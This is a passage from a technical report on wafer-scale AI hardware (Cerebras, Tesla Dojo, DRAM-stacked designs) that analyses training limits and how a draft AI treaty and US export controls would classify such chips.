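If streaming weights is the problem, an operator could try to keep them on the wafers, as Cerebras does for inference. At 16 bytes per weight, two trillion weights would need

32,000 GB ÷ 44 GB ≈ 730 wafers

for one copy of the model, before any activations. The 9,300 wafers of the estimate could hold 12 complete copies.

This arrangement would solve the batch problem. Suppose the model has 120 layers and each layer forms one stage of a pipeline. Each copy then needs roughly 480 sequences per step to keep its stages busy about 80% of the time. With 8,192 tokens per sequence, 12 copies would use a batch of 47 million tokens, which is far more reasonable than 390 million or 3.1 billion.

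The activations would also be manageable. The first stage has to store them for about 240 sequences and the last for only one. If the model represents each token as 16,384 numbers and each layer saves one set, the activations for each copy of the model total about 3.9 TB, which would fill about 90 more wafers.

No layer would fit on one wafer. Each layer has about 17 billion weights, which take up 267 GB with their gradients and optimizer data, so it would have to be split across six wafers. Each wafer could hold some of the layer's experts, but then every token would have to travel to the wafers that hold its experts and back at every layer. Xie and colleagues believe that even the CS-4's connections are too slow for this in inference. Training can tolerate delays better because many tokens are in progress at once, but it still has to move all the data.

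If the optimizer's data stayed in MemoryX, the wafers would hold only six bytes per weight, two for the weight and four for its gradient. A copy of the model would then need about 270 wafers, and MemoryX would exchange data with them only once per step. Each layer would still take up more than two wafers. A developer could make the layers smaller to fit, but the model would then have either fewer weights or many more layers, and a much deeper model is slower to run and harder to train.

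### Which limit comes first

The main obstacle is the bandwidth into and out of the wafer. Storing the weights is not a serious limit, since MemoryX can hold them in ordinary DRAM. Storing activations is a limit for sparse models, but mainly because the low bandwidth requires so many tokens on each wafer. Keeping the model in SRAM avoids the large batches, but wafers that share a layer are then limited by the same low bandwidth between them.

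The bandwidth formula also shows how large a training run is possible without unusual methods. With the later Jais 2 batch of 15.7 million tokens, WSE-3 wafers could train a dense model with about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and Turbo wafers could reach 4×10^25. For comparison, Transformer reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100s for 90 to 100 days, or roughly 2.5×10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. A batch of 100 million tokens would raise the Turbo figure to 2.6×10^26, about half of Grok 4's total. For a model that used one in eight of its weights per token, each of these wafer limits would be an eighth as large.

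Cerebras wafers could probably train a dense model on the scale of GPT-4 with methods close to those that have already worked. Reaching the 2026 frontier with a sparse model would require a change in the training method, much more bandwidth, or DRAM on the wafer. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, their designs with DRAM trained models 1.53 times as fast on average as Cerebras's weight streaming. This advantage is fairly small, but their method focuses on dividing a model within a single wafer, and the batch problem appears only when thousands of wafers work together.

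The hardware figures behind this conclusion are reliable, because Cerebras publishes the bandwidth and memory and independent analysts use the same numbers. The effect of very large batches is much less certain, because frontier developers may know how to use batches that look wasteful by public standards. Software is the least certain part. No completed run on record has used more than 64 Cerebras machines, and in a cluster of 9,300 some would fail during a 100-day run. The software would have to replace them without losing much work, and Cerebras has not yet shown that it can do this near that scale.

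## Tesla Dojo: tested chips reassembled on a wafer

Tesla's Dojo was a wafer-sized processor built from separate dies. It had about 120 times the external bandwidth of a Cerebras WSE-3. Tesla designed it to train the neural networks behind its cars' driver-assistance software. TSMC joined 25 tested dies on each wafer, and Tesla called the finished module a training tile.

### The D1 chip and the tile

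Tesla's engineers presented the D1 processor die at the Hot Chips conference in 2022. *The Microarchitecture of Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer*, by Talpes, Williams and Sarma, describes a 645 mm² die with 354 cores, made on TSMC's 7 nm process. Each core has 1.25 megabytes of SRAM, for a total of about 440 megabytes per die. A core takes up about 1.8 mm², roughly 36 times the area of a core on the WSE-3.

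In each clock cycle, a core's matrix unit can do 256 multiplications and 256 additions. The clock runs at 2 GHz, so the whole die performs

354 × 512 × 2 billion ≈ 362 trillion operations per second.

That is exactly the 16-bit speed Tesla advertises, so Tesla's figure is a dense one, unlike Cerebras's.

A tile has 25 of these dies in a 5 by 5 array, with 40 smaller input/output dies around the edge.

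| | Dojo training tile | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | TSMC 7 nm | TSMC 5 nm |
| Processor silicon | 25 dies, 16,125 mm² in total | One piece, 46,225 mm² |
| Cores | 8,850 | 900,000 |
| SRAM | 11 GB | 44 GB |
| Dense 16-bit speed | 9 petaflops | 15.6 petaflops |
| H100-equivalents | 9 | 16 |
| Bandwidth off the wafer, each way | 18 TB/s | 0.15 TB/s |
| Power | about 15 kW | about 23–27 kW |

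The tile exchanges data with the outside through input/output dies, which TSMC made separately and placed only at the edge. Cerebras cannot place transceivers only at the edge, because its wafer repeats the same pattern throughout. Each side of the tile can send 4.5 TB per second and receive as much.

Neighbouring D1 dies exchange 2 TB per second over transceivers along their edges, with 576 on each die. SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive* (2021) explains that an ordinary package has too few contacts for so many connections. TSMC's other advanced packages could hold only two or three reticle fields' worth of silicon at the time, so wafer-scale packaging was the only option.

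Cutting the dies apart slows messages between them. A message takes one clock cycle to reach the next core on the same die, but about 100 nanoseconds, or 200 cycles, to cross to the next die. Cerebras's uncut wafer avoids this delay.

### How TSMC puts a tile together

TSMC's name for the process is InFO_SoW, for "integrated fan-out, system-on-wafer". The main steps are:

1. TSMC makes the D1 wafers and cuts them up. Testing identifies the good dies.
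2. Machines place the good dies on a carrier wafer. TSMC fills the gaps with dummy pieces to keep the surface uniform, as Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's wafer-sized Dojo processor is in production* describes.
3. An epoxy moulding compound sets around the dies and holds them in place. The industry site SemiWiki calls the result a "reconstituted" wafer.
4. TSMC builds redistribution layers over the whole wafer to connect the dies to one another.
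5. Voltage regulators go directly onto the wafer, attached with solder. Tesla adds connectors at the edges and a liquid-cooled plate on the face opposite the regulators.

The finished wafer needs no interposer, package substrate or circuit board. Yu (2021) reports in *TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D* that the wafer's copper lines are 5 micrometres wide, half the width of those in the conventional multi-chip package TSMC compared it with. Its power connections also have 97% less impedance, so less voltage is lost on the way to the dies.

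Current enters the tile from behind, as in a Cerebras machine. McLellan (2021), in *NOT CHIPS*, reports that the tile takes in power at 52 volts and that its regulators supply 18,000 amperes to the dies. At 15 kW, that means the dies run at about 0.8 volts. According to SemiAnalysis' *Tesla Dojo*, the D1s use only about 10 kW of the 15 kW, and the rest goes to power conversion, wiring and communication. In its own tests, TSMC had kept a 7 kW wafer below 90°C. Tesla's tile gives off about twice as much heat but spreads it over more silicon.

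Most of the equipment is the same as in ordinary advanced packaging. InFO was first used to package phone processors, and TSMC has shipped it in high volume since 2016, according to TSMC's *Integrated Fan-Out (InFO) Wafer Level Packaging*. A phone-chip line already has machines for placing dies, moulding them and adding wiring, and the wiring step uses existing chip-factory equipment, according to SemiWiki. The unusual work comes at the end, when power modules, connectors and a cold plate have to fit a whole wafer.

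Dojo also seems to have competed with other AI chips for packaging capacity. Zuhair writes in *Tesla is Reportedly Opting for Packaging Services from Intel Foundry* that TSMC's lines were so full of CoWoS work that Tesla's small orders were no longer viable there.

### Discarding bad dies before assembly

Cerebras has to work around every defect on its wafer, whereas Tesla could discard bad dies before assembly. At the defect density Cerebras uses, 0.001 per mm², about 52% of dies the size of a D1 would have no defects. If TSMC assembled tiles from untested dies, the chance that all 25 were perfect would be

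0.52^25 ≈ 1 in 10 million.

Testing removes nearly all of this risk. It also lets Tesla use larger cores, since a serious defect in a D1 means discarding one die instead of a whole wafer.

Tesla did not require perfect dies. In *Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training*, a talk on the complete system, Chang, Kurian and colleagues say that each tile uses "fully functional dies". But Talpes and colleagues explain that software can avoid dead cores as long as every router on the die works. "Fully functional" therefore seems to mean that messages can cross the whole die, even if a few cores are dead.

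Assembly adds its own risk because each tile requires 65 successful die placements, counting the input/output dies. If each placement succeeds 99.9% of the time, 94% of tiles will have no misplaced die. At 99%, only 52% will.

The wiring then has to work across the whole wafer. InFO is a "chip-first" process, meaning the dies are already in place when TSMC starts the wiring, so a serious wiring fault can waste 25 good dies. In CoWoS, a "chip-last" process, TSMC makes the interposer first and can reject a bad one before attaching any processors to it. Neither TSMC nor Tesla appears to have published a yield for Dojo's wafers. Yu reports a yield of more than 95% for a related package 91 mm square, which is much smaller than a tile.

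A failed tile would be a tolerable loss of silicon. About 80 D1s fit on a wafer, so the 25 flawless ones in a tile are the good output of roughly half a wafer. Tesla could also save some faulty tiles, because each D1 has a programmable routing table that can send messages around a failed neighbouring chip.

Smaller dies would help a factory with many defects, but they would make assembly more likely to fail. At five times the defect density, only 4% of D1-sized dies would be flawless. Replacing the 25 D1s with 100 mm² dies would take 161 placements, and if each succeeded 99.9% of the time, about 15% of tiles would have at least one misplaced die. The factory would also need a good packaging line, which a monolithic wafer mostly does without.

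### HBM on cards at the edge

Dojo did use stacked memory, in the form of HBM on the interface processors at the edge of the system. The tile itself had no HBM, only 11 GB of SRAM.

Chang and colleagues describe the interface processor as a card with 32 GB of HBM, which it can read at 800 GB per second. A host computer holds up to five cards, so the tiles along the edge it serves share up to 160 GB. The largest configuration Tesla described, the ExaPOD, had 120 tiles and 13 TB of HBM, which would take about 400 cards.

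Tesla seems to have added this memory because the first design did not work well without it. At the 2021 unveiling, Tesla presented the interface processors as a way to connect tiles to ordinary computers. SemiAnalysis warned within days that 1.33 TB of SRAM was far too little for a machine with over an exaflop (1,000 petaflops) of computing power. Byrne, in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*, reports that Tesla at first could not move data fast enough to make good use of the D1s, which had no memory interface of their own. Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, also say Tesla had to make the extra chip because the on-chip memory was not enough.

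The slides do not show how Tesla mounted the HBM beside the interface chip. Each HBM stack has so many data lines that the card almost certainly needed an interposer or something similar. Dojo would then have relied on HBM makers and a conventional advanced packaging line, in addition to InFO_SoW.

Dojo needed much less HBM than GPUs do, though. The speed and capacity of each card suggest two HBM stacks, so an ExaPOD would have had about 800. That is enough for only 160 H100s, which use five stacks each, but the ExaPOD's dense speed matches that of about 1,100. Inspectors who estimated computing power from HBM shipments would have found Dojo's memory but underestimated the machine about sevenfold.

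Tesla's software worked mostly from SRAM. At the start of a training run, it divided one copy of the model's weights among the tiles. Just before a layer ran, the tiles copied that layer's weights to where they were needed, then discarded the copies afterwards. This resembles Cerebras's weight streaming, except that the weights came from neighbouring tiles over fast links. An ExaPOD's SRAM could hold about 82 billion weights at 16 bytes each, but that would leave no room for activations.

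A larger model would have to stream its weights from HBM. Each tile's share of the HBM bandwidth is about 2.7 TB per second, so by the same calculation as for Cerebras, it would need

9×10^15 operations per second ÷ 2.7×10^12 bytes per second ≈ 3,400 tokens

to keep its cores busy, compared with 104,000 for a WSE-3. For a model like GPT-3, the activations for 3,400 tokens would take up about 8 GB of the tile's 11 GB. A training run of 5×10^26 operations in 100 days would require about 16,000 tiles at 40% utilization, but the enormous batches that hold Cerebras back would no longer be necessary.

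Patel and Kostovic were much less optimistic, writing that Dojo was "not useful for LLMs" because large language models need too much memory bandwidth. Relative to its arithmetic speed, Dojo had less than a tenth of an H100's HBM bandwidth, which is a serious handicap in inference. Their verdict may be too harsh for training, but the calculation above covers only the movement of weights, and there is no public record of Dojo training a large language model.

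### What Dojo trained, and why Tesla dropped it

Tesla had one tile running in its laboratory in August 2021 and planned a full system for 2022. Patel and Kostovic report that problems with the chip and the wider system, including power delivery, delayed volume production until mid-2023. In April 2024 TSMC introduced System-on-Wafer as a packaging service and said the first version, which held only logic dies, was already in production (TSMC, 2024). Clarke, in *Tesla's Dojo 'training tile' in production at TSMC*, identifies this version as Tesla's tile of 25 D1 chips.

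Tesla intended Dojo for the image and video networks in its driver-assistance software. Many of these were convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image and so need little memory for weights relative to the amount of computation they do. Patel and Kostovic thought Dojo suited these networks well. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in June 2023 that Dojo had been doing useful work for several months. But Tesla has not publicly named a finished model that Dojo trained, and it kept buying Nvidia GPUs.

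Dojo also stayed small. In July 2024, Musk expected it to reach the equivalent of about 8,000 H100s by the end of the year. If he meant dense 16-bit speed, that is about 900 tiles, or between seven and eight ExaPODs.

In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Tesla was disbanding the Dojo team and that its leader, Peter Bannon, was leaving. About 20 team members had already left for the start-up DensityAI. Musk called Dojo 2, the planned successor, "an evolutionary dead end" and explained on X that it made no sense to divide Tesla's resources between two very different chip designs. Tesla would concentrate on AI5 and AI6, the chips for its cars and robots, which he expected to be reasonably good at training too.

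None of these reasons is about wafer-scale packaging, and TSMC had shown that it could make the tiles. The packaging probably added to Tesla's difficulties, because supplying 18,000 amperes to a single module is hard and a custom design is expensive for a buyer that needs few modules. One ExaPOD takes 3,000 D1s, and about 70 wafers yield that many flawless chips. But a company with such small orders would struggle to pay for any training chip of its own, however it was packaged.

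Memory looks like the more important technical weakness, judging by what Tesla did next. Around the time of the shutdown, Zuhair relayed a ZDNet Korea report that Samsung would make the chips for a Dojo 3 and Intel would package them. Intel would use EMIB, which connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges instead of wiring across a whole wafer. Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3, now that AI5's design was in good shape.

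By November 2026, Tesla planned to abandon the SRAM-centred design and build Dojo 3 from several dies with stacked HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*. ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026) adds that Dojo 3 will combine side-by-side and vertical packaging, and that Tesla gave no speed, memory capacity or release date. The plan comes from presentation slides that 凤凰网's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026) calls "alleged" and that contain at least one error about an existing Tesla chip. If the slides are accurate, Dojo 3 will depend on the same memory makers and the same kind of packaging as most other AI accelerators.

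## Wafer-scale designs that add DRAM: Cerebras CS-6, TSMC SoW-X and research proposals

Cerebras also plans to add stacked memory. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 it announced the CS-6, which will have DRAM stacked on the wafer that holds its cores and SRAM. Cerebras says it began the project in 2024. The CS-6 will follow the CS-5, which is due in 2027. The company has not given the CS-6's release date, memory capacity, DRAM supplier or bonding method.

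Cerebras is adding DRAM on top of the wafer because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking and the chip already covers the largest practical area. Each wafer could then hold more of a model, and Cerebras promises a system about a tenth of the size. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) takes this to mean a smaller chip, but Cerebras's own text refers to the equipment needed to run a model. ServeTheHome infers that Cerebras will also reduce the SRAM to make room for more computing circuits. This is plausible because removing half of the SRAM would free a quarter of the wafer.

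A rough estimate shows how much DRAM could fit. One layer of a twelve-layer HBM stack holds 3 GB in about 88 mm², or 34 megabytes per mm². At that density, a single layer covering the whole chip would hold

46,225 mm² × 34 megabytes per mm² ≈ 1.6 TB,

about 36 times as much as the SRAM. A model with two trillion 4-bit weights would then fit on one wafer instead of 23.

Speed would depend on the DRAM's bandwidth, which Cerebras has not published. To generate 1,000 tokens per second for one user, a dense model of that size would need 1 PB per second of memory bandwidth. That is a twentieth of the bandwidth of the WSE-3's SRAM, but 125 times that of a B300's HBM.

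Cerebras presents the CS-6 as an inference machine, but the added memory could also help with training. At 16 bytes per weight, the same model would fit on about 20 wafers instead of 730. A cluster of 9,300 wafers could hold about 460 copies, and the weights would no longer have to stream in from outside. Keeping a 20-stage pipeline busy about 80% of the time takes roughly 80 sequences per copy, or 300 million tokens per step across the cluster. That is still a very large batch, but its size would be the same for sparse and dense models, whereas weight streaming needs at least 3.1 billion tokens per step for a model that uses one weight in eight.

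### Bonding one wafer to another

Before the CS-6 announcement, Cerebras had shown Xie and colleagues a concept in which a whole DRAM wafer is attached to the processor wafer by hybrid bonding. This joins copper contacts directly, without solder. The usual steps are:

1. The memory maker and the processor factory each finish their wafer with a layer of silicon dioxide, a kind of glass, with small copper pads set into it. The two patterns of pads mirror each other.
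2. Machines polish both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, leaving the copper a few nanometres lower than the glass.
3. A plasma treatment prepares the glass surfaces to stick together.
4. A bonding machine turns one wafer over, lines up the pads and presses the wafers together at one point. The glass sticks at room temperature, and the contact spreads outward in what engineers call a bond wave.
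5. An oven heats the pair to a few hundred degrees. Copper expands more than glass, so the pads meet and fuse.
6. A grinder thins one wafer from the back until it exposes the through-silicon vias, which carry power and data to the outside.

Hybrid bonding allows far more connections than solder. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* gives a spacing of 6 micrometres for one version of TSMC's bonding process, compared with about 40 for the solder bumps in an HBM stack. The closer spacing fits about 44 times as many contacts into the same area, or more than a billion across a Cerebras wafer.

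Cerebras could instead bond separate DRAM dies to the wafer, which would let it test them first. But SemiAnalysis reports that placing dies is slower and less accurate, with machines placing fewer than 1,000 dies per hour to an accuracy of one micrometre. Covering the wafer with one layer of 100 mm² dies would take about 460 placements, or roughly half an hour.

TSMC recommends wafer-on-wafer bonding for high-yield processes and for chips of equal size, so a DRAM maker would probably have to design a special wafer to match Cerebras's 84 fields.

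### Heat, warping and yield

Manufacturers already bond wafers in production, but normally cut the bonded pair into small chips. Xie and colleagues doubted that the method would soon work for a wafer that must remain a single chip, citing mechanical stress, heat and the behaviour of the bond wave.

Alignment is hardest at the corners of the chip, about 152 mm from the centre. If one wafer is 4°C warmer than the other during bonding, its corner pads will be about 1.6 micrometres out of place, which is a quarter of the spacing between contacts. A manufacturer of ordinary chips can discard misaligned ones from the wafer's edge, but Cerebras needs them all to work. The layers of metal and glass on each wafer also pull on the silicon and bend it. Cutting a wafer relieves much of this stress, but an uncut pair has to stay flat against its cold plate through repeated heating and cooling.

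Defects in the DRAM should be manageable, because software could avoid bad blocks of memory much as it avoids bad cores. Dirt between the wafers is more serious, because a particle one micrometre high can hold them apart over several millimetres, while the spare rows in Lal's model of the WSE-3 cover a patch only about 2 mm high. Cores under such a gap might still work, but they would have to fetch data from DRAM elsewhere on the wafer.

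Cerebras could afford some failures, because even a processor wafer and a DRAM wafer together would probably be a small part of a system's cost.

Heat could limit the design even if every bond worked. The Turbo gives off about 95 watts per square centimetre, and DRAM leaks charge faster as it warms, so it must be refreshed more often. One face of a Cerebras wafer touches the cold plate and the other receives power. All the processor's heat would pass through DRAM placed on the cooled face, while DRAM on the other face would need vias to carry tens of thousands of amperes. Cerebras has not said which face it will use. It has less room than Nvidia to solve the problem with colder water, because the CS-3 already depends on chilled water. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras's Oklahoma data centre runs a chiller plant to cool its machines with water at about 21°C, whereas Nvidia's racks accept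 water at up to 45°C.

### TSMC's SoW-X

TSMC's planned SoW-X is a wafer-sized system that uses HBM. It is a newer relative of the logic-only process TSMC used for Tesla's Dojo, now called SoW-P. Unlike the chip-first SoW-P, SoW-X is chip-last, like CoWoS. According to SemiWiki, TSMC first makes a wafer-sized interposer and then adds the chips.

TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, reports that a SoW-X wafer can hold up to 64 HBM stacks and 16 CoWoS modules. Sixty-four 36 GB stacks would hold 2.3 TB, as much memory as eight B300s. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* gives a maximum of 2,048 GB per second for an HBM4 stack, so 64 of them could deliver about 131 TB per second.

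When TSMC (2025) announced SoW-X, it promised 40 times the computing power of its then-current CoWoS packages and volume production in 2027. TSMC (2026) gave the date as 2029. TSMC also plans a larger conventional package for 2028, with about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks, and TrendForce reports that a version with up to 24 stacks will follow in 2029. A SoW-X wafer would then hold less than three times as much HBM as the largest conventional package.

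TSMC did not name a customer in either announcement. In April 2025, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC mulls massive 1000W-class multi-chiplet processors* reported that only Cerebras and Tesla used wafer-level integration, although TSMC expected others to want it. TSMC did not explain the delay, but it may mean that no large customer needs SoW-X soon.

### How much of the wafer to give to memory

Wang and colleagues, a team led by a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have studied how to divide the space on such a wafer. Their design software, WATOS, searches for the best combination of wafer layout and training schedule. They model the wafer as a square 198 mm on a side, with tested processor dies and HBM mounted side by side.

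Wang and colleagues illustrate the choice with three layouts. The first places six memory chips along two sides of each processor die. The second places three along one side, leaving room for a larger processor die and faster links to its neighbours. The third keeps the larger die but uses even less memory, freeing more of the die's edge for links.

They then compared four detailed designs.

| Processor dies | Combined speed | Memory per die | Memory per wafer | Memory bandwidth per die | Link bandwidth per die |
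|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (smaller dies) | 32.8 petaflops | 48 GB | 3.1 TB | 1 TB/s | 4.5 TB/s |
| 56 | 39.6 petaflops | 64 GB | 3.6 TB | 1.5 TB/s | 4.5 TB/s |
| 56 | 39.6 petaflops | 70 GB | 3.9 TB | 2 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| 48 | 34.0 petaflops | 96 GB | 4.6 TB | 2.5 TB/s | 3.5 TB/s |

In the three designs with larger dies, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth add up to 6 TB per second, because memory and links have to share the same edge. The 56-die design with 70 GB per die was the fastest throughout. The 48-die design was faster than the 64 GB one when the system stored all its activations, but slower when it recalculated some of them. Recalculation saves memory but requires more arithmetic, so it favours a wafer with more processors.

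All the results come from simulation. For the main test, Wang and colleagues compared their best wafer with eight Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs, whose memory they increased to match the wafer's. The GPUs took 1.75 times as long per training step. Wang and colleagues also tried other schedules on the same simulated wafer. Compared with their own schedule, a step took 2.45 times as long with Megatron, a training system written for GPU clusters, and 1.31 times as long with Cerebras's weight streaming. The paper's headline advantage of 1.53 over weight streaming therefore comes from comparing schedules on a wafer with DRAM, not from measuring a Cerebras machine.

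Much of the gain came from using memory more evenly, since the first stages of a training pipeline store far more activations than the last. WATOS moves the overflow to dies with free memory and places those dies nearby, so the data travels a shorter distance.

The hardware assumptions are optimistic. Wang and colleagues assume that each large die performs 708 trillion operations per second, about twice the actual figure for Tesla's D1, which has nearly the same area and uses the same 7 nm process and clock speed. They also assume that each GPU runs at about twice its dense 16-bit speed, so the comparison may still be fair.

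The layout is a bigger problem, because eight dies in a row, each at least 25.2 mm wide, already exceed the 198 mm available. The 56 dies leave about 57 mm² per die for memory, but 70 GB requires roughly two HBM stacks, which cover about 176 mm². A real wafer would need fewer processors or less memory. SoW-X, with its 64 stacks, is probably a better guide to what a factory could make.

Wang and colleagues also simulated a system of four wafers. Llama 3 405B needs 5,670 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer data, which fits on two of their wafers. The four wafers outperformed 32 GPUs even when the links between wafers carried only 400 GB per second. This is encouraging for wafers with low-bandwidth external links, but four wafers are too few to test the batch problem that would arise with thousands.

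Cerebras intends to stack the DRAM on top of the processors, which would end the competition for area and edges. Wang and colleagues expect memory use to remain uneven along the pipeline.

### A Chinese design that stays with SRAM

Another Chinese proposal, *Ouroboros* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses no DRAM. Its only memory is 54 GB of SRAM on an uncut wafer the same size as Cerebras's. The team, mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designed it only for inference.

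Ouroboros does its arithmetic inside the memory. Each of its roughly 14,000 cores holds 4 megabytes of SRAM, divided into 32 arrays. Circuits built into each array multiply the weights by the incoming activations as the core reads them, then add up the results. This saves the energy of moving the weights to a separate processor. The SRAM arrays cover about two-thirds of each core, which helps explain how a wafer made on an older, 7 nm process could hold more SRAM than the WSE-3.

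The Ouroboros wafer processes one token per pipeline stage instead of a whole sequence, so it needs very little space for activations. This works well for most language models, in which each token depends only on earlier ones. It works less well for models in which tokens also depend on later ones. On one such model, T5-11B, Ouroboros averaged 0.7 times the speed of the systems it was compared with.

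Across the main tests, it processed 4.1 times as many tokens per second on average and used 66% less energy per token than Cerebras's WSE-2. The throughput advantage was 5.4 times for models with 13 billion weights and 2.8 times for those with 32 billion. At one byte per weight, the larger models leave about 22 GB for key-value caches, too little to keep the pipeline full. Liu and colleagues simulated their own wafer, and the competing systems, including Nvidia's A100 and Google's TPU v4, were several years old.

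Training would be much harder. At 16 bytes per weight, 54 GB holds a model with only 3.4 billion weights. An array also cannot compute while it is being written, and training rewrites every weight at each step.

Neither Chinese paper reports a manufactured wafer. Wang and colleagues based their dies on TSMC's 7 nm process, and Liu and colleagues used an academic design kit that imitates a 7 nm process. Ouroboros would better suit a country short of HBM, because WATOS needs advanced packaging and about two HBM stacks per processor die. But a wafer like Ouroboros could not replace the machines that train frontier models.

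### Which steps come back

| Design | Status | Stacking, bonding and interposer steps | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-6 | Announced, no date | DRAM stacked on the processor wafer, probably by hybrid bonding; no interposer announced | None announced |
| TSMC SoW-X | Planned for 2029 | HBM stacking, a wafer-sized interposer and placement of dies and stacks | Yes |
| WATOS | Simulated | HBM stacking, wafer-scale wiring and placement of dies and stacks | Yes |
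| Ouroboros | Simulated | None | No |

If Cerebras bonds a DRAM wafer directly to the processor, it could still truthfully tell investors that it uses no HBM and no CoWoS. But it would depend on a memory maker and a bonding line, and the claim that its wafers avoid stacking would no longer be true.

The memory might not come from the three companies that dominate HBM. PieceMakers, a Taiwanese designer backed by the DRAM maker Nanya, plans to ship custom DRAM for hybrid bonding in 2027, according to *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026). *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (Knight, 2026) reports that the American company d-Matrix already has a processor design with DRAM stacked beneath the logic. Neither product is wafer-sized, but both give chip designers a way to get stacked memory without buying HBM.

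## How a draft treaty and US export rules would classify a wafer-scale chip

A rule that controls AI chips has to define them, and a definition written with HBM accelerators in mind may miss a WSE-3. Two sets of rules are detailed enough to check: a draft treaty and US export law, which Cerebras already has to follow.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors' approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce these limits, governments would gather AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Owners could keep only small groups of chips elsewhere.

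### One wafer against a limit of 16 H100s

Inspectors would monitor any set of AI chips whose computing capacity or "accelerator memory" exceeds that of 16 H100s. That is 15,824 teraflops (trillion operations per second) or 1,280 GB. The drafters count dense 16-bit speed, which for a WSE-3 is about 15,625 teraflops, or

15,625 ÷ 989 ≈ 15.8 H100s.

| | H100-equivalents | Memory in the package | Over the limit? |
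|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | No, exactly at it |
| One WSE-3 | 15.8 | 44 GB | No |
| Two WSE-3s in one building | 31.6 | 88 GB | Yes, on speed |
| One WSE-3 Turbo | 31.6 | 44 GB | Yes, on speed |
| CS-4 rack (three Turbos) | 95 | 132 GB | Yes, on speed |
| One Dojo tile | 9.2 | 11 GB | No |

A single WSE-3 is 1.3% under the limit. Cerebras could take it over by switching on 11,500 of the chip's 70,000 idle cores or raising the clock speed by 1.3%. The Turbo has the same silicon and is at almost twice the limit. The drafters would need to specify whether the limit applies to the speed at which a chip is sold or the highest speed its silicon can reach.

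One unmonitored wafer would do little harm. The drafters set the limit at 16 H100s because that many, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, would take two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. A WSE-3 would take about four years, because it is no faster at 8 bits than at 16. The drafters also say the limit might have to drop to eight H100-equivalents, which would cover every WSE-3.

Two wafers clearly exceed the limit if they work together. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a shared task, or sit in computers connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. A WSE-3's external connection runs at 1,200 gigabits per second.

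The draft treaty's definition covers "any set of AI chips", and every example the drafters give contains many chips, so it is unclear whether a single chip like the Turbo counts. They presumably meant to include a single chip that exceeds the limit, but they should state this in the treaty.

### Memory on the wafer and beside it

The memory limit hardly affects a wafer that keeps its data in SRAM. An owner would need 30 WSE-3s to exceed 1,280 GB, and their combined speed would be almost 30 times the limit on speed. But if the 6 TB of DDR5 in the server beside each CS-3 counts as accelerator memory, a single CS-3 has nearly five times the memory limit. The drafters do not define "accelerator memory", but for an H100 they count the 80 GB of HBM in its package.

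The memory limit is meant to stop owners from splitting a banned training run among many small groups of chips. At 16 bytes per weight, 16 H100s can hold a model with 80 billion weights, while a WSE-3 that streamed its weights from the DDR5 server could train one with about 375 billion. The treaty would still forbid the owner from linking many such sites for one run, but the memory limit would no longer restrict the size of the model.

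Counting all the memory in a computer would be too broad, because it would cover ordinary servers with plenty of DDR5 and one modest accelerator. The drafters could instead count whatever memory holds the weights, gradients and optimizer data during training, but inspectors would then have to examine how each machine was set up, since GPU owners can also keep some of this data in server memory. Lowering the speed limit to eight H100-equivalents would be simpler and solve the problem for the WSE-3.

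### The article on chip production

Under Article VI of the draft agreement, inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication until it is installed in a declared facility. They would monitor steps including HBM production, logic chip fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. A WSE-3 uses no HBM, but the article applies to any facility that makes or could make AI chips, so it would cover both TSMC's factory and Cerebras's plant in Sunnyvale. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

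The problem is in the commentary, where the drafters write that inspectors could tell current AI chips from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialized matrix-multiply components, "among other factors". A WSE-3 has neither HBM nor a GPU's large matrix units. Its 215 mm width would still distinguish it from a phone chip, but a checklist based on HBM could miss a smaller AI chip that uses SRAM. This is easy to fix because the drafters leave the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex.

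Article VI would also let the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, cap the number of AI chips made each year. Such a cap would count a Turbo as one chip, although it is equivalent to about 32 H100s, so the council would need to set the cap in H100-equivalents.

The head of the treaty's technical body could change the size limit for clusters immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. A new definition of accelerator memory would have to go through the ordinary process, in which either country could veto it.

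### US controls on memory stacks and processors

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Entry 3A090 on its control list covers AI processors and, since December 2024, the memory stacks that go into them.

The memory control, 3A090.c, applies to DRAM that delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre of package area. An HBM3 stack delivers about 9. Exporters need a licence to send such stacks to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The control does not apply to a WSE-3, which contains no DRAM, or to a finished GPU, because BIS treats a package that combines HBM with a processor as a processor.

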